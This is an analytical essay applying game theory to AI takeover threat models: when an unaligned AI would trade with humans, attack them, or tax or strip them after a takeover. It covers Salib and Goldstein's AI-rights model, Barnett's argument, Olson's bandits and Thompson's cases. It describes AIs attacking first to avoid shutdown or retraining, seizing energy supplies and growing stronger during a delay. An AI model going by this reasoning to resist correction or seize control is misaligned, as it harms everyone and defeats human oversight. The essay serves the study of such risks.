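# Does patience make AI agents cooperate with humans or take over?

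## Patience, repeated games and the conditions for cooperation

In economics and game theory, patience is the weight an agent gives to later payoffs relative to present ones. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, and one of its best-known findings is that agents who care enough about the future can keep up cooperation that would collapse if they met only once. A grain merchant who expects twenty more years of business with a customer has good reason not to sell him a bad sack today. Some writers on AI safety have applied this idea to AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals through many steps with little supervision. They suggest that a patient AI agent would trade with humans, or at least leave them alone, because it would have so much future business to lose.

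Conquest, like cooperation, can pay off late. A ruler who cares about the next hundred harvests might spend this year's on a war, since victory could bring in all of them, while a ruler who cares only about this year's would not. In *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2009) describe it as accepted wisdom in the social sciences that repeated dealings increase cooperation, but they argue that in many actual disputes, including wars and lawsuits, open conflict becomes more likely as the future matters more. They do not reject the accepted wisdom, which holds where the loser of today's quarrel can still make trouble tomorrow, but they study settings where the loser may not be able to.

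### Measuring patience

The usual measure of patience is the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which an agent multiplies a payoff for each period of delay. An agent with a yearly δ of 0.9 values 100 units next year the same as 90 today, and 100 units in ten years the same as about 35 today. At a δ of 0.5, those figures drop to 50 and about 0.1.

Most of what follows concerns whole streams of payoffs. A stream of 1 unit now and 1 in every later period is worth

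1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1/(1 − δ),

which comes to 2 at δ = 0.5, 10 at δ = 0.9 and 100 at δ = 0.99. The step from 0.9 to 0.99 looks small, yet it multiplies the value of a permanent income by ten. A discount factor also means little without its period: 0.9 per year is roughly 0.9997 per day, so the same agent looks far more patient in a relationship with daily dealings than in one with yearly dealings.

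An agent may also discount later payoffs because they might never arrive. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, separates time preference, at a rate ρ, from the chance ω that the game stops after the current period. Together they give a discount factor of (1 − ω)/(1 + ρ). If someone has a time preference of 5% a year and her trading partner has a 10% chance of going out of business each year, her effective discount factor is 0.9/1.05, or about 0.86, compared with about 0.95 from time preference alone. An agent that has no time preference but expects a 50% chance of surviving to the next period has an effective discount factor of 0.5, so it weighs future payoffs exactly as an immortal agent with δ = 0.5 would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), John Nash pointed out this equivalence in comments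 on a report of the early 1950s.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod popularised the phrase "shadow of the future" for how expected later dealings influence what agents do now. This influence grows as the effective discount factor rises. People have used the idea to explain why villagers are more courteous than city dwellers and why customers tip better in restaurants they expect to visit again.

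Patience is distinct from planning skill, caution and attitude to risk, though these traits often accompany it. Planning skill is the ability to work out distant consequences. A student may care a great deal about her retirement but be bad at pension arithmetic, while a skilled planner with a low δ could forecast the year 2060 accurately and give it almost no weight. Caution means holding back until one knows more. A patient agent often has reason to wait, but if it believes an opportunity is about to close, its concern for the future is a reason to act at once. Attitude to risk affects even choices that involve no delay, such as 50 units for certain against a coin toss for 100, both payable today. McBride and Skaperdas mention a taste for risk as a cause of conflict separate from the shadow of the future. The calculations below assume an agent that is neutral about risk and can do the arithmetic,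 so patience, measured by δ, is the only one of these traits that varies. Real agents, human or artificial, may not fit these assumptions, and evidence that a system can execute long plans is not by itself evidence that it is patient.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

The standard model of a temptation to cheat is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get the credit for it. In 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play the game a hundred times in a row. The Princeton mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to inform on each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version about trade. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would most like to own both. Each must decide whether to hand over a cap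 or keep it. Each is better off keeping the cap whatever the other does, so the swap that both want does not happen.

The following numbers have that structure. Each entry is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other side cooperates | Other side cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Cheat | 5 | 1 |

Cheating pays 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a cheat. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Mutual cheating is the game's only Nash equilibrium, that is, the only pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. (Game theorists say "defect" for what the table calls cheating, and label the four payoffs T for temptation, R for reward, P for punishment and S for sucker, with T > R > P > S. They usually add that R must exceed the average of T and S, so that the players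 cannot do better by taking turns at exploiting each other. Here 3 exceeds 2.5.)

Repetition changes the incentives because players can punish cheating in later rounds. But the effect depends heavily on how the repetition ends. Suppose both sides know that they will play exactly ten rounds. Both cheat in the tenth because there are no later rounds in which they could be punished. Since both will cheat in the tenth round regardless, cooperating in the ninth brings no benefit, and both cheat there too. The same reasoning, which theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier round. For any fixed and commonly known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is cheating throughout.

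In practice, people in long games of known length behave much as they do in games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds. David Kreps and colleagues offered one explanation in 1982. If a player thinks the other side might simply return favours, that player has reason to cooperate until near the end. This cooperation depends on the players' uncertainty about each other, so better-informed players might cooperate less.

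An open-ended relationship has no known last round, so backward induction has nowhere to start. Rasmusen compares a game of exactly eight periods with one that may stop after any period but lasts eight on average. After seven periods, the players in the fixed game have one round left and no reason to cooperate in it. If the open-ended game is still running, its players can expect eight more periods, just as they could at the start.

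### How much patience is enough

Let two players with the payoffs above meet indefinitely, and let each follow a simple rule: cooperate until the other side cheats, then cheat forever after. Theorists call this rule the grim trigger. Against it, a player who always cooperates collects 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − δ). A player who cheats now collects 5 once and then 1 in every later period, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Here δ is the effective discount factor, with the chance of the relationship ending already inside it. Cooperation is the better choice when

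3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. In general, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), which is the gain from a single breach divided by the difference between the temptation and punishment payoffs.

| Effective discount factor | Value of cooperating | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |
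| 0.99 | 300 | 104 |

Waiting to cheat does not help a player, because they face the same comparison in every period. The threat is credible because once one side has started cheating forever, the other side's best reply is to do the same.

An agent can fall below the threshold because it cares little about the future or because it doubts the relationship will last. A person with a δ of 0.9 needs to think the relationship has at least a 56% chance of surviving each period, and a perfectly patient person needs 50%. The threshold also depends on the payoffs. In an example from Rasmusen, the payoff is 7 for cooperating, 8 for cheating and 0 under punishment. A δ of only 0.125 is enough there, because cheating gains 1 once and loses 7 in every later period. If cheating in the present example yielded 50 on one occasion, with everything else unchanged, cooperation on that occasion would need a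 δ of about 0.96.

Permanent punishment is the harshest response available, so 0.5 is the minimum δ. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, notes that the grim trigger can sustain cooperation in less favourable conditions than any other strategy. Milder rules require more patience. Under Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other side's previous move, a player could alternate between cheating and cooperating, collecting 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. With these payoffs, Axelrod's condition for deterring both this and permanent cheating is a δ of at least about 0.67. Another mild rule is to punish for a fixed number of periods and then forgive. Each period of punishment reduces the cheat's payoff by 2, the same as the original gain, but the loss comes later, so a single period never deters a player whose δ is below 1. Two periods deter a player whose δ is at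 least 0.62, and three deter one whose δ is at least 0.54. Patient players can therefore use more forgiving rules, because even a short punishment matters a lot to them.

### The folk theorem

The general form of this result is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew of it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved a version that uses the threat just described. If players discount the future little enough, they can indefinitely sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than they would get from some equilibrium of the one-off game. They do this by agreeing that after any breach everyone will play that equilibrium for good.

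In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved that with two players, any feasible average payoffs above both players' floors can arise in equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1. A player's floor is the lowest payoff that the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. With more players, the result needs a technical condition that lets the group reward those who carry out a punishment. Punishing can lower the punisher's own payoff, and without a reward the threat of it may not be credible enough to deter anyone. The equilibria are "subgame perfect", meaning that carrying out each threat is in the punisher's interest when the time comes.

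In the prisoner's dilemma above, the floor is 1, the payoff from mutual cheating. The theorem therefore covers steady cooperation at 3 each, but also much less attractive arrangements. Suppose one player cooperates in every round and the other cheats in every second round. The first averages 1.5 and the second averages 4. The exploited player still does better than 1, so with enough patience he accepts the arrangement. By the same kind of calculation as before, he needs a δ of about 0.84 if the penalty for refusing is permanent mutual cheating. Patience can therefore sustain an unfair deal as well as a fair one, though in this example the unfair deal requires more patience from the exploited player.

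Mutual cheating also remains an equilibrium at every discount factor. Against someone who will always cheat, cooperating lowers a player's payoff from 1 to 0 and doesn't raise later payoffs. Raising δ past the threshold adds cooperative equilibria without removing this one.

Rasmusen shows that with sufficiently patient players, practically any pattern of cooperating and cheating over any finite number of rounds is consistent with some equilibrium. Almost nothing two very patient agents did over a thousand rounds would contradict the theorem. He concludes that a theorist who finds a pleasant equilibrium in an endlessly repeated game must still explain why the players would end up there rather than in one of the countless others. I think the same demand applies when the players are humans and AI systems, because a proof that a patient AI could cooperate doesn't show that it is likely to.

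### What the result takes for granted

The derivation above relied on three working assumptions: the same game recurs, the players notice breaches, and the injured party can still punish.

Recurrence concerns both how long the relationship lasts and whether its terms stay the same. Rasmusen allows the chance that the relationship ends to vary from period to period, as long as it stays small. The folk theorem fails if that chance climbs towards one, as a person's risk of death does with age, even if it never reaches one. The terms can also change, as in McBride and Skaperdas's example of lawsuits. A verdict strengthens the winner's property rights against later challengers, so the two parties are no longer playing the same game, while a settlement out of court leaves both sides roughly where they were.

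If the victim detects each breach only with probability *q* and otherwise keeps cooperating, the threshold for δ in the running example rises from 0.5 to 1/(1 + *q*). A victim who catches half of all breaches can deter only partners with a δ of at least 0.67, and one who catches a tenth can deter only those with a δ of at least 0.91. If the victim never detects a breach, the threat of retaliation gives an agent that discounts the future even slightly no reason to cooperate.

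False alarms also damage cooperation. If two players use the grim trigger and each wrongly sees a breach once in a hundred moves, their cooperation will last about fifty rounds on average and then never return. Friedman entered the grim trigger in Axelrod's two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It came 7th of 14 in one and 52nd of 62 in the other, largely because it never resumed cooperating with opponents that had defected only to test it. Tit for Tat won both tournaments, but when both players use it and occasionally make mistakes, each mistake sets off a long run of retaliation. Over time their average payoff falls to 2.25, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins.

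The players must also be willing to carry out the punishment. After a breach, the grim trigger leaves both sides with 1 per period when both could have 3, so they have an obvious reason to talk it over and start again. A player who foresees this will not be deterred by the threat. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, find that in many games the prospect of renegotiating strictly limits how much cooperation the players can sustain.

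The last condition is the ability to punish. If the injured party can push the cheat down only to 2 per period, the minimum discount factor needed for cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.67. At 2.9 it is 0.95. If the cheat can count on 3 or more per period after the breach, no discount factor below 1 makes cooperation worthwhile, and a more patient agent has no more reason to cooperate than an impatient one. McBride and Skaperdas note that a loser eliminated in war cannot punish anyone in later rounds, so the threats that keep the peace in the standard model may be missing altogether when one side can make a move that ends the game.

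## The argument that a patient AI would rather trade than fight

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026, circulated as a draft in 2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein present what they believe is the first formal model of conflict between humans and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems that can do most human work and carry out long plans of their own. They argue that under present law, each side's best strategy would be to destroy or permanently disempower the other. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that a long run of ordinary trade becomes worth more to both sides than a single attempt to seize everything.

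The argument covers AI systems that have goals that conflict with human goals, can anticipate what others will do, and have "moderate power". A moderately powerful system has some chance of escaping or ending human control, but would run a real risk in trying.

### A game with one round

The model has two players, humanity and AI, each of which can either attack or ignore the other. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI attacks by doing whatever would permanently stop humans from pursuing their goals. A partial attack is of little use to either side, because the opponent could recover and strike back, so each attack is an attempt to seize lasting control. A successful seizure involves losses, but it ends the other side's ability to punish, whereas cheating brings an immediate gain and leaves the victim able to punish later. Each entry below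 is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other side attacks | Other side ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Ignore | 0 | 3,000 |

These are the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma multiplied by a thousand. Peace produces 6,000 in total. If only one side attacks, it gets everything that survives, which is 5,000. If both attack, two thirds of the 6,000 is lost. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does.

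Humans would attack because the law now treats an AI system as its developer's property. If a company owns a system whose goals overlap 40% with its own and can replace it with one whose goals overlap 80%, it has every reason to do so, and courts, police and perhaps armies would back the company if the old system resisted. The company gets the whole benefit of the replacement but shares the risk of retaliation with anyone the AI expected to take the company's side. An AI that foresees this does better to attack first. The threat of legal penalties would not deter it, because it already expects the worst that humans could do to it.

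Salib and Goldstein call their payoff numbers schematic in the draft and say that only the relationships between them matter. That is right for a single round, because attack is the better move with any four numbers in the same order. They also acknowledge that other games, in which attack is not always better, could describe the situation, and that this would change some of their results.

### Why contracts might work where a treaty would not

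A treaty in which both sides promise not to attack would not solve this, because nobody could enforce it. If an AI broke the treaty and won, no courts, and perhaps no humans, would be left to hold it to account.

Protective rights, such as a right not to be switched off, would not help much either. In an example from the draft, Salib and Goldstein suppose that such a right leaves the AI with 1,500 when it obeys humans who exploit it, which beats the 1,000 it would get by fighting. Humans keep 3,500. But humans lose every unit the AI gains, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will honour the right. The arrangement is also fragile, because it fails if a lone attacker gets 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans then cannot hand over the necessary 1,000 and still prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone, which would give them 3,000.

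Trade creates new value for the two sides to share. Without courts, a sale is a prisoner's dilemma, and Salib and Goldstein give it the same payoffs as the earlier example: 3 each for a completed deal, 1 each for no deal, and 5 for a cheat who takes the goods or the money and gives nothing back. If a court makes the cheat pay damages and legal costs, the cheat's payoff falls to 2, less than the 3 from honest dealing. An AI with contract rights could make a series of bargains, such as designing a vaccine in return for computing time, each small enough for a court to enforce.

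However, contract law deals only with cheating. A court can make an AI pay for a vaccine it failed to deliver, but it cannot punish an AI that has destroyed the court. In this model, only the loss of future trade would deter a seizure, so the argument depends on how much that trade is worth to the attacker today.

### Adding up the trades

The draft merges the two games. In each round, either side can honour its contract, breach it or attack. Play continues until someone attacks. If only one side attacks, it finishes with 5,000. If both sides keep trading, each gets 3 per round, so after 1,667 rounds each has more than a lone attacker's 5,000.

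In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein say that they ignore discounting, and that including it would in general just mean that cooperation needs more rounds to come out ahead. With a constant gain per round, that is true only for extremely patient agents. Endless trade at 3 per round is worth 3/(1 − δ), so it beats the attack only if

3/(1 − δ) > 5,000, that is, δ > 0.9994.

Trade overtakes the attack after 1,824 rounds at a δ of 0.9999 and after 3,583 rounds at 0.9995. At 0.999 it never does, because even an infinite series of trades is worth only 3,000.

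Whether 0.9994 is a demanding figure depends on how long a round lasts, which the authors do not specify.

| Length of a round | Gains from trade per year | Time for trade to add up to 5,000, without discounting | Yearly δ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 1,095 | 4.6 years | 0.80 |
| A week | 156 | 32 years | 0.97 |
| A month | 36 | 139 years | 0.993 |
| A year | 3 | 1,667 years | 0.9994 |

A fairly impatient AI would still choose trade if rounds were daily, but if they were yearly, an AI that discounted the future by even a tenth of a percent a year would choose to attack. The sizes of the payoffs therefore matter a great deal here, although only their order matters in the one-round game. The AI's choice depends on how large a year's gains from trade are compared with the gains from an attack, which the article does not estimate. Salib and Goldstein do expect contract rights to lead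 to many billions of agreements, which suggests that the yearly gains could be large.

The δ in these calculations is the effective discount factor, so it includes the chance that trade will stop. Even an AI that trades daily and has no time preference would prefer to attack if it thought the chance of humans shutting it down or cancelling its rights was more than about 20% each year.

If the gain from trade grew by a fraction *g* each round, the AI would need less patience, and the condition would become δ(1 + *g*) > 0.9994. An AI with a δ of 0.99 per round would then need gains to grow by about 0.95% per round, and one with a δ of 0.95 would need about 5.2%. The paper describes the long-run returns to trade as becoming astronomical, but its model keeps the gain at 3, so the total rises only because there are more rounds.

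### The three-round version

The draft's appendix contains a shorter game, with three rounds. Each side gains 4 in any round in which both honour their contracts, while a lone attacker finishes with 10, so three rounds of trade yield 12 and beat the attack. The numbers are small to keep the calculation short, but they make one round of trade worth 40% of an attack, compared with 0.06% in the main text, so any δ above about 0.82 is enough for trade to beat attacking.

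Cooperation survives the last round here, unlike in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, because the 10 is the attacker's total for the whole game. An AI that trades for two rounds, earning 8, and then attacks finishes with 10, which is less than the 12 it would get by trading again. If the attack instead added 10 to the 8 it had already earned, the AI would finish with 18, so it would attack in the third round. Backward induction would then undo cooperation in the first two rounds as well.

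The same way of counting affects the long game. As trade makes humans richer, it also increases what an attacker could take from them. Suppose that the two sides trade for 10,000 rounds and save everything, so that each holds 30,000. In the one-round game, a lone attacker got five sixths of what peace would have produced. The same share of the combined 60,000 is 50,000, so an attack would add 20,000 to what the AI already has. The AI would still lose only 3 per round in trade, so it would hold back only if its δ were above 0.99985.

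Even when trade is worth more than an attack, it is the better choice only if a side expects the other to trade too. If the other side is about to attack, attacking yields 1,000 and trading yields nothing, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. This is called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other. Salib and Goldstein argue that the players would settle on trade, partly because it is "risk dominant", which roughly means that it is the better bet for someone who thinks the other side is equally likely to trade or attack. At those odds, attacking yields 3,000 on average, so trade must be worth more than 6,000 to be the better bet, and the δ needed rises to 0.9995. With the appendix's numbers, attacking and trading tie at 6, although Salib and Goldstein describe cooperation there as uniquely risk dominant.

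They suggest that humans could reduce the doubt by granting rights early, while AI systems are still too weak to fight. Humans would then be giving up the chance to exploit those systems, which is more convincing than a promise. They also cite evidence that trade has helped keep the peace among humans. Indian cities with a history of commerce between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. However, these findings concern groups that would still have to live beside each other after a fight, while the model is about a fight that leaves only one side standing.

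### Getting rich within the law

Matthew Barnett (2024), who writes about AI governance, shared the draft in a post also titled *AI Rights for Human Safety* and said it matched many of his own thoughts. He argues for trade without a payoff table, using the example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Even without human values, it could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. If it were far more skilled than any human, it could earn far higher wages, so great ability alone is not a reason to steal. A takeover could fail and get the AI destroyed or punished, and each ally it recruited would make exposure more likely.

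He adds that agents with long plans especially need predictable laws, and that seizing human wealth would undermine those laws for everyone. Newer models would also eventually make each AI obsolete. An AI that helped rob humans because they could no longer defend themselves would set a precedent for newer models to rob it in the same way.

The argument's weak point is its claim that lawful wealth serves an unaligned AI as well as takeover would. That might be true for an agent that wants only a limited amount, but an agent that always wants more paperclips would also want the resources that humans own and won't sell. Suppose that lawful trade would eventually bring it 60% of the world's resources, that a successful takeover would bring 90% and destroy the rest, and that a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. If the rewards arrive at the same time either way, the agent does better to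 attempt a takeover when its chance of success is above two thirds, however patient it is.

The argument from precedent works only if there are many AI systems that cannot trust one another to stop at robbing humans. Salib and Goldstein think it is plausible that the first artificial general intelligence will be a single actor, even if it exists as millions of copies, because copies with identical goals could coordinate. Such an AI might see takeover as the surest way to prevent anyone from building its replacement. The case for lawful accumulation is strongest if no small group of AI systems could take over the world.

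### What seized capital would earn

Comparing 5,000 with 1,667 trades treats the gain from attacking as a lump sum and the gain from trade as an income. But power stations, mines and data centres would keep producing after the AI seized them. If the 5,000 is the present value of everything they will ever produce, it should rise with δ, just as the value of trade does, and a very patient AI would value the attack at far more than 5,000. If the 5,000 is a stock of capital, the comparison leaves out the income from it.

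If we read it as capital, we also need to make a correction that favours peace. In the one-round game, each side has 3,000 when nobody attacks, but in the merged game a trading AI gets only 3 per round. If it also has the 3,000, an attack adds only 2,000, and trade is the better choice at any δ above 0.9985.

If capital earns a return of *r* per round, the attacker gets an extra 2,000*r* in every later round and gives up 3, so it gains from attacking if *r* is above 0.15%. This threshold is the same at any δ, because patience raises the value of both incomes in the same proportion. (If the attack also caused a large immediate loss, patience would favor attacking, since a patient agent is more willing to accept a loss now for income later.) With daily rounds of trade, the return must exceed about 55% a year, which is far more than ordinary investments earn. With weekly rounds the threshold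 is 7.8% a year, and with yearly rounds it is 0.15%. So the result again depends on how much humans and AI systems would gain from trading with each other.

### Would an AI do better with humans or without them?

A common objection is that humans will soon have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect humans to remain better than AI at some tasks for a while, perhaps delicate manual work, but they don't think this will last. Their longer-term answer is comparative advantage, the principle that a less capable worker can be worth hiring if it frees a more capable one for more valuable work. Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice should hire Betty, because she can earn $500 in the half hour she saves. An AI is unlikely to run short of time, since it can copy itself, but it might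 run short of chips. It could then gain by paying humans to maintain its servers and keeping its computing power for whatever it values most.

The argument holds only if human labour does not use up the resource that the AI lacks. People can live without AI chips but not without energy, so an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. The argument's proponents hope that a very capable AI would remove such a shortage, for instance by getting fusion power to work.

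Comparative advantage explains why trading is better than doing everything oneself, but not whether trading is better than taking what others have. Alice gains $200 a year by hiring Betty as a tax accountant. If she could take Betty's house without risk, and lost only Betty's services, she would gain the house and lose $200 a year. Humans hold land, energy and raw materials that an AI could use, so its choice depends on whether human labour and knowledge are worth more to it than those resources. An AI might also hope to keep humans working after seizing control, in which case it would have the same reasons to spare them that a ruler has to spare subjects.

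Over a long enough period, an AI ends up wealthier under whichever option makes its wealth grow faster, even if it starts with less. Suppose an AI has wealth of 3,000 under peace and would have 5,000 after an attack. If its wealth grows by 5% a year alongside humans and by 3% without them, peace leaves it wealthier after about 27 years, so a more patient AI has more reason to choose peace. If the rates are reversed, the attacker's lead keeps growing. Even an attack that left the AI with a fifth of its peacetime wealth would then put it ahead after 84 years.

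Nobody knows which rate would be higher, but some of the proposed safeguards would slow an AI's lawful growth, and with it the gains that are supposed to keep it peaceful. The proposal pairs AI rights with duties that could forbid an AI to improve its own capabilities without human oversight, or to get better at tasks where humans still have the lead. It would also deny AI systems a right to copy themselves. These rules would also make it harder for an AI to win a fight.

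### How powerful the AI can be

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of intermediate power, a range they think is wide. Humans can control a less powerful system whether or not it has rights. A more powerful system could defeat humans with almost no loss or risk and would gain nothing from trading with them, so in that case, they write, humans are dead either way.

They give the example of a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gives each of them more than that. If the AI grew stronger and had a 90% chance of winning, it could expect 72% from war and would keep the peace only if it got at least that much. A bargain would still exist, but the ordinary wages and prices in the trading model might not lead to it.

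One proposal is to increase what an AI stands to lose by attacking. An off switch that only sometimes worked would help, and so would a "dead hand" system that crippled the production of advanced chips if humans were defeated. Losing those chips might do far more harm to an AI than to humans. An AI could avoid these losses only by winning almost instantly, before humans could destroy anything.

The rights could make an AI more dangerous, since it could spend its earnings on weapons, influence or research into its own abilities. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights the two sides would fight anyway, so at worst the rights would delay the conflict. This reply depends on the prisoner's dilemma correctly describing how humans and AIs would interact without rights. They also concede that the delay might do harm, because a moderately powerful AI could use the time to become a high-power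 one, and humans would then lose whatever chance they had of winning at the start. A patient AI would be well suited to that strategy because it loses little by waiting.

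## Would a patient AI spare people it had already overpowered?

Salib and Goldstein's argument for trade no longer applies if an AI can defeat humans with almost no loss to itself. Economists who study dictatorship offer a reason to think the defeated might survive even then. A conqueror can take all his subjects' wealth once, or leave them working and tax them for as long as he rules. He may prefer to tax them if he cares about later years.

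Even if restraint after a takeover counts as cooperation, it differs from trade between parties who can each punish the other or walk away. When humans can still do those things, an AI deals fairly with them partly because of what they could do to it. An AI that shows restraint after a takeover leaves people alive and productive although they can no longer resist, and it can change its mind whenever this no longer benefits it.

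### Roving and stationary bandits

In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China, taxed heavily and kept much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, used his army to suppress bandits and defeated a large roving band led by a man known as White Wolf. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson asked why most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to roving bandits, even though he robbed them continuously and the bandits soon left.

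His answer is that roving bandits compete with one another. The next gang will take whatever the last one leaves, so no gang has a reason to hold back and nobody has a reason to produce anything worth stealing. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can take a regular share of what his subjects produce. They know they will keep the rest, so they go on working and saving.

How much the ruler takes depends on how people respond to taxes. Suppose a territory would produce 100 without taxes, and output falls by 1 for every percentage point of tax. A 90% tax brings in only 9, because output falls to 10. The ruler does best with a 50% tax, which reduces output to 50 and brings him 25. His subjects keep the other 25, which leaves them much better off than they would be among roving bandits, but much worse off than in an orderly society without him. Olson compares such a ruler to a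 rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf that preys on elk.

The ruler also gains from roads, order and other public goods, in proportion to his share of the country's income. If he takes a third of any increase, he will spend until his last dollar adds three dollars to national income. His subjects would want him to spend well past that point. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proved that a governing majority that earns market income takes less from the rest of society than an autocrat does, because heavy taxes reduce the majority's own earnings as well as its tax receipts. An AI with no stake in human wages would be in the autocrat's position.

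This assumes that the ruler expects to stay in power. According to Olson, an autocrat who cares only about the next year gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield that year. Suppose he can gain 100 by felling a forest, or tax the people who live off it at 10 a year, starting now. The taxes are worth 10/(1 − δ), so he leaves the forest standing only if his discount factor δ is at least 0.9. A ruler with no time preference but a one-in-five chance of losing power each year has an effective discount factor of 0.8, so he cuts it down. Olson thinks this gave subjects good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king", and that they might welcome a dynasty for the same reason, even though the king's son was rarely the best person to rule.

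Even a patient autocrat has trouble getting the full benefit of his patience. People would invest more if they could trust him never to confiscate anything, but no judge can hold him to that promise. They also know that he might fall ill, face a coup or be replaced by someone less patient. Olson therefore regards his own model as too optimistic about economies under autocrats.

### Thompson's four cases

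In *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (November 2025), the economist Henry Thompson applies this reasoning to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He assumes that the AI doesn't care about human welfare but wants resources, such as zinc that humans produce. Little has been published about the paper. A short Marginal Revolution post with the same title (2025) describes it as a welcome contribution to a literature that still needs building, but not the final word.

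Thompson begins with an AI that humans can still punish. It prefers stealing zinc to buying it, but prefers buying it to stealing it and being sanctioned. Humans will impose the sanction only if they lose less by doing so than by letting the theft pass. If they would lose 10 from the theft and 4 from the sanction, the threat is credible and the AI buys the zinc. If they would lose 15 from the sanction, they tolerate the theft and the AI steals. Patience doesn't matter here because the AI compares payoffs within a single encounter.

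In his second case, the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but equally strong AIs hold neighbouring territories. If the local AI takes everything, people move part of their production to a rival that takes less, and they never return. The local AI may therefore prefer to "skim", taking little enough that they stay. This works only if the AIs don't collude and people are able to leave. Human rulers have often stopped people from leaving, as with serfdom and the Berlin Wall.

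Each AI must also keep the others out of its own territory. If several AIs can rob the same people, they are roving bandits, and having more of them makes things worse. Olson observes that a lobby with 1% of a country's income has no reason to stop grabbing until the damage to society is a hundred times its own gain, and the same would be true of an AI with a hundredth of the spoils. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, finds a related weakness in a milder setting, where AI agents inside firms divert computing capacity to unauthorised tasks. Diversion makes useful computing more valuable in production, which gives the agents a reason to go back to production. But it also raises the risk of a loss that all humans share, and that loss would reduce the return from production more than the agents' reward from diversion.

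The third case has one AI, or several that collude, and nowhere to flee. Thompson's AI can now trade with people, tax them or strip them, which means taking everything they have. Three quantities decide between taxing and stripping:

- S is what the AI gets in the period when it strips them.
- T is what it gets from taxing them, in every period.
- s is what it gets in each period after it has stripped them.

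Thompson assumes that S is larger than T and T larger than s. (T here stands for tax, not for the temptation payoff of the prisoner's dilemma.) The AI taxes if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s). The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from stripping people, and the bottom is how far the AI's income drops afterwards. With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the threshold is 4/8, or 0.5.

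| Discount factor | Value of taxing | Value of stripping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 28 |
| 0.99 | 600 | 208 |

The same formula applies to the flight case. Income drops there because people have left, whereas in the monopolist's case it drops because people who have lost everything see little point in producing more. Thompson expects a superintelligence to exceed the threshold easily, since a digital mind can be backed up and has no natural lifespan.

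In his last case, each AI has only one opportunity to take from humans, perhaps because many AIs have uncertain claims on the same people. The AI would take any large stock of zinc that humans had already produced, so humans produce only what they need to live on and offer to make more if the AI pays first. The AI has to wait for delivery, so it agrees only if it is patient enough. If trade is worth 5 to the AI and ignoring humans is worth 3, it ignores them unless its discount factor between payment and delivery is at least 0.6.

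This case is weaker than it looks. Thompson does not let the AI take back its payment once it has the zinc, although an AI that strong could do so unless people had already used up what they received. He also assumes that the AI would do better to ignore people who own almost nothing than to rob them, because it could put the energy and computing power to better use elsewhere. That is plausible if zinc is all they have, but even the poorest farmers occupy land that the AI might want.

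Thompson concludes that catastrophe occurs only if humans cannot impose credible sanctions, they have no exit, and the AI is impatient. This follows from his assumptions, one of which is that the AI earns more by taxing people (T) than it would after stripping them (s). If it could earn at least as much after stripping them, the threshold would be 1 or higher, and no amount of patience would protect anyone.

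### What restraint leaves people with

Thompson calls the monopolist a "rational autocrat". People make no choices in that part of the model because nothing they could do would affect the AI's payoffs. The AI never trades with them because it gets more by taxing them than by paying them. Patience moves people from the worst outcome to the second worst. Thompson acknowledges that human welfare falls with each of his extensions, and he says that enslavement fits naturally into the analysis.

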